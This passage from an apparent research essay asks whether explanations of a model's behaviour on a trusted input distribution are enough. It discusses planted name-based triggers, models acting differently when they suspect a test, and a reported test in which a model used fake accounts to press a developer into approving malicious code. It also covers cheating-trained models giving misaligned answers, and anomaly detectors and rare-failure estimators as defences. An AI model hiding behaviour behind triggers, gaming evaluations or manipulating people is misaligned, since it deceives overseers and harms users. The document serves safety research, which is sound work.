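A model may have a trigger, an input feature that sets off behaviour the model doesn't otherwise show. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) created a trigger using data that looked harmless. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were lists of numbers, so the data contained no German words. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these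 examples, and it never answered in German.

Next, they mixed the same 5,000 examples with 100,000 ordinary number lists written for users with other names or no name. A model trained on this mixture answered 72 per cent of general questions in German if the question mentioned Michael. It never answered in German on control questions, which had a different name or none.

If D consists of the control questions, no number of samples will reveal this behaviour, and an explanation of the model on D can be perfect without mentioning it. Adding all the training data to D might not help. The model answers in German when the name Michael appears with an ordinary question, and neither the control questions nor the training data contain that combination. In the training data, the name always appears with a request for numbers, to which the model has learned to reply with numbers. An analyst who suspected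 the name could test it in a minute, but without that suspicion they would have no reason to choose it over any other word.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple explanation for why the clean examples matter. In the first dataset, the name and the number task always occur together, so the hidden trait could go with either, and training mostly ties it to the task. In the clean lists, the same task appears without the trait, which leaves the name as the better clue. An image classifier showed the same effect. It learned to call digits "7" when they had a white patch in the corner, and it did so far more often after the researchers added correctly labelled digits without patches.

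They also tried a more worrying trait, training Qwen3-8B on examples of an assistant cheating on small tasks, with an instruction that nearly asked it to cheat. Developers sometimes use such instructions in the hope that the model will tie the bad behaviour to the instruction and behave well without it. When the training data also included clean examples, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 15.7 per cent of the time under the instruction, compared with 6.7 per cent when it was trained on the cheating examples alone. Under a normal instruction, the rate stayed close to that of the model before this training. A similar instruction that was not in the training data also brought out some of the bad behaviour.

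These models are small, and the researchers built the datasets to produce the effect, so we can't estimate from these experiments how many released models have hidden triggers. But the experiments show that a model can behave perfectly on a large and sensible D while a common first name in the input changes most of its answers.

#### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects that it is being tested, which makes the tests an unrepresentative D. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90 per cent of test conversations and 10 per cent of real ones, and fails only when it doesn't suspect one. Failures are then possible in 10 per cent of test conversations and 90 per cent of real ones, so they can be nine times as common in real use as in the tests. If the model suspected a test in 99.99 per cent of test conversations and still in 10 per cent of real ones,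 failures could be 9,000 times as common in real use.

Nobody can do this calculation for a current model, because the necessary figures aren't known. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released by Anthropic in November 2026, gives one of the inputs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of automated tests, and a second model scored them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's internal states showed it treating the situation as a test, and connected this to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema criticises the card because it contains little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size.

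This matters in disputes about how real models behave. The UK AI Security Institute ran a test in which Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models did better because of better training or because they noticed the test. As with "odd" and "greater than 3", both explanations fit the test results but predict different behaviour in real use.

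More realistic tests help only partly. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic says it chose case studies from transcripts in which the model never says it suspects it is being tested, but acknowledges that this is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness. It adds that simulated deployments never perfectly match real ones.

The score for Mythos 5.2 does give some support to distribution-relative explanations, however. It came from examining the model's internal states on test inputs, which is the kind of evidence that an explanation relative to D provides. This evidence can't show what the model will do when it doesn't suspect that it is being tested. But it can indicate that the tests are not a fair sample of real use, which a record of the model's answers might not.

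### How much current evidence rules out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a developer argues for safety under these conditions. It distinguishes two kinds of misalignment, meaning that a model has aims its developers didn't intend. Pervasive misalignment would affect the model's behaviour generally, and the report holds that a severe case is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Context-dependent misalignment shows up only in certain situations, and here the report claims only that the expected harm is low and that safeguards would probably limit it.

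The weaker claim is what we would expect from the sampling arithmetic. Tests drawn from almost any D will reveal a problem that affects most conversations, but they may all miss one that arises only in a particular context. The report's stated limitations include the possibility that some forms of context-dependent misalignment are more harmful and harder to find than Anthropic expects, and that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

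METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They call their review relatively lightweight and based it only on the report, so it assesses the evidence in that document and doesn't show that the models are misaligned.

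A safety argument based on a model's inability to carry out a catastrophic plan depends less on the input distribution D than one based on good behaviour in tests. If a model can't carry out such a plan, it can't do so on any input, including one an attacker has chosen. This worst-case claim is useful, but it gets weaker as models become more capable. Testers also still have to establish a model's limits by sampling, and a model that concealed its abilities could defeat those tests.

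Experience after release is also evidence, since real use is the only input distribution that nobody has to simulate. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This evidence is very useful for assessing common failures, but it comes too late to prevent a serious one, and we can learn little from it about a trigger that nobody has used yet.

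These documents bear on premise 4 because they show how well the people with the most access can currently state D and what they can infer from it, though none of them tests a mechanistic explanation of a whole model. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

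### Uses that don't need an adversarial guarantee

A defender of the sufficiency claim can reply that the adversarial demand is unfair because no method fully meets it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, write for the UK AI Security Institute that developers cannot yet guarantee that advanced systems will always behave as intended. Neither ordinary testing nor monitoring a model while it works can guarantee this. If an explanation relative to D beats the alternatives, imperfection is a poor reason to reject it.

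That is a good argument for using such explanations, but it doesn't show that they suffice in general. If somebody needs to know that no input will make a model leak customers' details, an explanation relative to D isn't enough, even if nothing else is either.

The defender's better point is that many uses never involve this demand:

| Use | Inputs that matter | What the explanation must cover |
|---|---|---|
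| Debugging a known mistake | The input that caused it, and others like it | New samples from D |
| Auditing a known behaviour, such as whether a lending model relies on postcodes | The applications the lender receives | New samples from D |
| Editing a behaviour | Inputs the edit should change, and ordinary ones it should leave alone | New samples from a D that includes both |
| Offering a model to new users | The new users' inputs | A foreseeable shift |
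| Estimating serious failures over billions of uses | Whatever inputs cause them | Rare inputs within D |
| Ruling out hidden triggers, or ways for attackers to get past safeguards | Anything an attacker could send | Inputs chosen by an adversary |

Someone who is debugging already has the input on which the network failed. An explanation is sufficient if it leads to a repair that works on that input and on a fresh batch of similar ones, even if it doesn't cover unrelated inputs such as poetry. Editing requires an explanation that covers more inputs, because people also want to know about side effects. Vigouroux and Sharkey needed a second stream of ordinary text for this reason, but such text is easy to collect, so people can still state the wider D.

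For uses like these, an explanation relative to D can plausibly be enough if the use depends only on inputs that appear reasonably often in D and the explanation passes its tests on D. Many published explanations fail such tests. The original indirect-object circuit, for instance, does not reproduce most of the model's mistakes on the kind of sentence it was meant to explain, so it would be a poor guide to debugging them.

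A use can also move down the table even if the question stays the same. An audit of postcodes needs only new samples from D if nobody has tried to influence the result. But the auditor faces an adversary if the lender knows which applications the audit will use and can train the model to ignore postcodes on those and rely on them elsewhere. The same is true if the model can distinguish an auditor's applications from real ones.

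## Explaining a trusted distribution and flagging departures from it

Hidden triggers and attackers are a problem for any explanation that must hold on unseen inputs. The best defence of the sufficiency claim uses mechanistic anomaly detection to avoid that requirement. For each new input, researchers check whether the network produces its output for the same reasons as on a trusted distribution D. If it doesn't, they withhold the output or investigate.

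This would help with a model like the one that answered in German when a question mentioned Michael. Nobody would have to guess the trigger in advance, because when a user's question includes the name, the detector only has to detect that the model is processing that question differently.

### Checking for the normal reason

Paul Christiano proposed this method in 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. In his main example, a diamond sits in a vault and a model predicts what the vault's cameras will show. On D, whenever the cameras keep showing the diamond, it is still in the vault. The explanation for the model's predicting this picture is roughly that it represents a stable object reflecting light into the cameras. If a thief is about to swap the diamond for a perfect fake, the model predicts the same picture, but this explanation no longer accounts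 for the prediction.

Christiano's method is meant to detect when a network processes an input unusually, rather than when the input itself is unusual, as in ordinary anomaly detection. The two can differ because a network may process a strange input in its normal way or an ordinary-looking input in an abnormal way.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a financial assistant that trades shares, moves money between accounts and pays taxes. A separate program gives it a high reward if its actions look legal and make a profit. The method would then work as follows:

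1. Choose a clean D, on which the assistant earns its high rewards by trading well.
2. Find features of the network that account for the high average reward on D. An estimator that relies on these features should correctly conclude that the average is high.
3. Take a new input on which the assistant again earns a high reward.
4. Use the same features to estimate the reward on this input.
5. If the estimate is high, the usual reasons account for the reward. If it is low, something else produced the reward, perhaps money laundering that the reward program missed, so flag the input.

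The thesis also gives a much smaller example, a program that accepts three numbers *a*, *b* and *c* if the larger of *a* and *b* equals the larger of *b* and *c*. The usual reason is that *b* is at least as large as the other two, as in (3, 7, 5), where both maximums are 7. The program also accepts (9, 2, 9), but only because *a* equals *c*. An estimator based on the usual reason would predict that the program accepts (3, 7, 5) and rejects (9, 2, 9). The second prediction is wrong, so the method flags (9, 2, 9).

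Nobody has an estimator that can do this for a real network. The thesis proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient estimator can meet three natural requirements at once: agreeing with known proofs, staying consistent when it splits a problem into cases, and never giving a probability below 0 or above 1. Christiano suggests that causal scrubbing might supply a suitable kind of explanation instead.

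*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal view from a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the method as "mostly on the back burner". According to the post, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or provided serious evidence for it. For now, this defence of the sufficiency claim relies on a tool that researchers hope to build.

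### Omitting a direction without forgetting it

In the two-weight example, the input (1, 0) has a component along a direction in which inputs from D have none. The explanation can omit this direction, but an alarm can flag the input only if someone has recorded the direction.

The record only needs to identify the directions that D leaves empty and include the original weights. Researchers don't need to understand those directions. The remainder in parameter decomposition serves a similar purpose, but a pruned network has no such record. Under the legitimacy claim, researchers can leave flat directions out of an explanation, but that isn't a reason to discard the information.

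Two of the detectors that Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* differ in this way. One first projects every example onto the directions in which the trusted examples varied. This would turn (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5), which looks ordinary. The other uses a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many separate features, and counts the features that are active on a new example but never were on the trusted ones. Nobody has to know what those features mean.

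The researchers used the projection because they had too few trusted examples to estimate the variation in every direction. In a small sample, many directions show no variation only by chance, and a detector that treats them all as suspicious will raise many false alarms.

### Tests on language models

Johnston and colleagues trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer questions differently depending on the name that came with each question. The models learned to answer correctly for 16 names and to follow a faulty rule of thumb for 16 others.

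The trusted examples were easy questions with four names from the first group. The test examples were hard questions with 12 new names from each group. Every test example was therefore somewhat unfamiliar, and the detectors had to pick out the ones where the faulty rule applied.

The researchers scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a random anomalous example gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. With only the trusted examples, the best detector averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. When detectors could also use the unlabeled test examples, the best averages rose to 0.94 and 0.79.

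The results varied widely with the subject. The table gives the range of AUROC across datasets, with each dataset's score averaged over the detectors.

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (five datasets) | 0.86–0.96 | 0.89–0.97 |
| Other subjects (five datasets) | 0.49–0.91 | 0.42–0.53 |

On three of the other five datasets, Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two groups of names, so there was nothing to detect. It had learned to on the remaining two, about city populations and the sentiment of a text, but the detectors still did no better than chance on average. The population questions were an unfair test because the balance of right answers happened to reverse between the easy and hard questions, but the sentiment questions did not have this problem.

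Some results suggest that the detectors respond to more than the model's answers. On many questions, the faulty rule gives the right answer, so you can't tell from the answer which method the model used. The best detector scored 0.93 on these questions for Mistral and 0.81 for Llama, compared with 0.96 and 0.77 on questions where the faulty rule gave a wrong answer. But the names are part of the prompt, so a detector could be responding to an unfamiliar kind of name instead of a faulty rule. Detection was much easier on many datasets when each group had only one name, which suggests that names do help detection.

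Johnston and colleagues don't report how many anomalies their detectors catch at a fixed false-alarm rate, but AUROC allows a rough estimate. If the scores of normal and anomalous examples formed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 would catch about 20 per cent of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Suppose a bank's model answers a million questions and handles ten of them dangerously. The detector would flag about two of the ten, along with 10,000 harmless questions. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 would still miss about half of the ten.

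None of these detectors starts from an explanation of why the model does well on trusted examples. Most only learn what its activations usually look like, so their failures don't show that Christiano's full proposal would fail. Some detectors come closer by estimating how much each attention head affects the answer. They usually did worse than the detectors based on activations, but sometimes did slightly better than chance where those did no better than chance. Johnston and colleagues conclude that methods like these may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses probably require better detectors and tests.

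### Estimating rare failures in advance

A developer can't use a detector to learn before release how often a model will fail. In its other line of work, ARC tries to estimate this rate from the network's internal structure, including for failures too rare to appear in any sample.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested how well different methods could estimate the probabilities of rare outputs with only 65,536 runs of a model. They used three small transformers and eight artificial input distributions, such as random strings of Python tokens. For each model and distribution, they chose 256 tokens that the model ranked first on between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs.

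**Importance sampling** searches for inputs that trigger the rare output, makes them more common in the sample, and then corrects for the oversampling. If an input is 1,000 times as common in the sample as in D, each time it triggers the output counts as one thousandth of an occurrence.

**Activation extrapolation** doesn't require an input that triggers the rare output. The better of the two versions records the model's final activations on 65,536 inputs and splits each into two parts, one of which lies along a direction that favours the rare output. It then pairs every first part with every second part, giving about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and counts how many would produce that output. This assumes that the two parts vary independently.

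Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because searching for a trigger can be hopeless. If a model scrambles its input with a secure cryptographic function, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the scrambled results as random makes it easy to estimate how often that output occurs.

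A later comparison is less favourable to searching for triggers. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Without this adjustment, importance sampling often estimated zero probability for the rarest outputs. In a safety test, an estimate of zero is dangerous because it suggests that the failure can't happen.

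Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into stages. For example, a one-in-a-billion event might consist of nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of following from the last. At each stage, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the output and makes small random changes to them.

When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat all the others on two of the three models and tied with extrapolation on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate. Someone auditing a model for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer overestimates to underestimates.

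Both activation-based methods still start by running the model on samples from D. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates a network's average output without running it on any inputs. The paper studies multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve. Its method starts with the input distribution and approximates the distribution of each layer's activations from that of the layer before. It tracks the average activations, how activations vary together, and some of the ways their distribution departs from a bell curve.

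On networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the best versions had about a thousandth of the squared error of sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, they had a tenth to a hundredth of sampling's error. With eight, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling.

The advantage was largest for rare events. With enough computation for about 5,700 samples, ordinary sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,700. The new method's typical error was still below 30 per cent of the true probability for events 100 times rarer, about one in 570,000.

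These networks were untrained, which makes the result much less relevant to safety. The method works well when any pattern it ignores behaves like random noise, but training creates non-random patterns. AIcrowd, which runs a contest with ARC to improve such methods, calls the problem "remarkably hard" for trained networks.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to solve this problem by monitoring training, recording each piece of structure as it forms, and using these records to improve the estimates. Developers could then estimate the probability of a catastrophe and train the model to lower that probability. ARC's post argues that monitoring training is necessary because someone could disguise a finished network's weights so well that nobody could work out what they do. Bogdanov and colleagues' undetectable backdoors are a reason to take this possibility seriously.

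Even a perfect estimate would depend on the choice of D. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a D wide enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model might meet in use. This is a clever defence of premise 4, because D would then cover every input that matters. But the estimates might have to be extremely small. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. If D made them all equally likely, ruling out a single dangerous text would require showing that the failure rate was below 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, whereas the rarest outputs in these experiments had probabilities of about 10⁻⁹.

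Wu and Hilton have a less demanding purpose, which is to detect a model that behaves well in training but badly whenever its input contains clues that the model is in real use. Such a model would fail on a whole class of inputs, and that class could be far more common in a wide D than any single text.

### How structure responds to a small change in D

For foreseeable shifts, it would help to know which parts of a network depend most on the exact mix of inputs. *Susceptibilities* measure this dependence. They come from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models with many flat directions. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced them for small language models.

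The method averages some measurement of a component, such as an attention head, over a range of possible weights, giving more importance to weights with a low loss on D. If D shifts slightly, for instance towards legal text or code, different weights have a low loss and the average changes. The susceptibility is the rate at which this average changes as the shift begins.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) breaks this down by giving each pair of a context and a next token its own susceptibility. These average to zero over D, and the susceptibility for a new mix of data is their average over that mix. Suppose D is 20 per cent code, where a head has a susceptibility of 2, and 80 per cent prose, where it has one of −0.5. The average over D is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. If the new mix is 30 per cent code and 70 per cent prose, the average is 0.6 − 0.35 = 0.25, so moving towards this mix would increase the measurement.

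Susceptibilities could help with weight directions that are flat on D. Adding inputs that depend on such a direction rules out some of the weights that D allowed, which can change the measurements of the components involved. A large susceptibility would then be a warning that an explanation made on D may need revising once those inputs are added.

*Patterning* (2026) offers evidence that susceptibilities reflect how networks learn. Reweighting training examples according to a pattern in the susceptibilities made the induction circuit in a small language model form earlier or later. In a bracket-matching task, a related method could select which of two algorithms a network learned.

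But susceptibilities describe the response at the start of a gradual shift, and the response to a large shift may be different. Someone also has to specify the shift, so susceptibilities don't help with a trigger that nobody suspects. They are better suited to deciding when to update an explanation than to flagging a single input.

### Objections and replies

**Unusual behaviour may be harmless.** Suppose nobody tries to rob the vault on D. If the model later predicts that the diamond will stay in view because a clever defence stops a thief, that reason is new, so a detector could flag it just as it would flag a thief tampering with the cameras. Christiano considers such false alarms a serious problem, but says people can accept them where they only need to know which cases to examine more closely. A system restricted to familiar mechanisms could also be very capable.

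He also suggests using several sensors. If the diamond rests on a pressure plate, the camera and the plate both give their normal readings because the diamond is safe, whether a theft was prevented or nobody attempted one. A thief who tampers with both sensors produces matching readings without the diamond being safe. A detector could therefore look for where the causes of the two readings meet. The idea is promising, but nobody has shown that it works in a large network.

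**Harm may come from familiar mechanisms.** A model that has been answering honestly might use the same knowledge and planning to deceive people. Christiano hopes a good explanation could still tell these cases apart. On D, the model's answers vary because the facts vary, while its policy of answering honestly stays the same. When it starts to deceive people, its answers vary for strategic reasons. A detector that checked only which parts of the network were active would probably miss this difference.

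Some harm involves no abnormal processing. If a caller convincingly impersonates a customer, the bank's model may give out that customer's details as it would to the real customer. In such cases the explanation of D may be more useful than the detector, because it covers the mechanism responsible. A reader could discover from it that the model never properly checks who is asking.

**D may already contain the bad behaviour.** If the sensors were tampered with in a few of the trusted examples, a complete explanation of D would include tampering among the normal reasons. Christiano proposes choosing a small number, ε, larger than the share of the behaviour that bad reasons could account for. The method then tries leaving out different reasons, as long as the rest account for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on D. It flags a new input if any permitted set of remaining reasons fails to account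 for the behaviour on that input.

Suppose three separate reasons account for 90, 9.7 and 0.3 per cent of the behaviour, and ε is 1 per cent. The method can leave out only the rarest reason, so it flags inputs that depend on that one. No one has to know whether that reason is tampering or something harmless.

The rule causes more false alarms. If half of the behaviour came from 100 harmless reasons, each accounting for 0.5 per cent, the method could leave out any one of them, so it would flag half of all the cases in D. Christiano expects these false alarms to be manageable if ε is small enough, which requires a D with very little bad behaviour in it. The rule also fails if an explanation can be an arbitrary list of cases, because the list could always include the new input among the good ones.

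**The check can flag an input only after it arrives.** This is less of a problem if people can withhold the output until the check is finished. They could then shut the system down, work out the right response and train the model on that input. Recognising an attack once the input is available should also be far easier than finding a hidden trigger in advance. But Christiano accepts that this may not be enough when the stakes are high, since even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, and people might be unable to judge the right response to the flagged input. In those situations, developers would need to know about the failure before they deploy the system.
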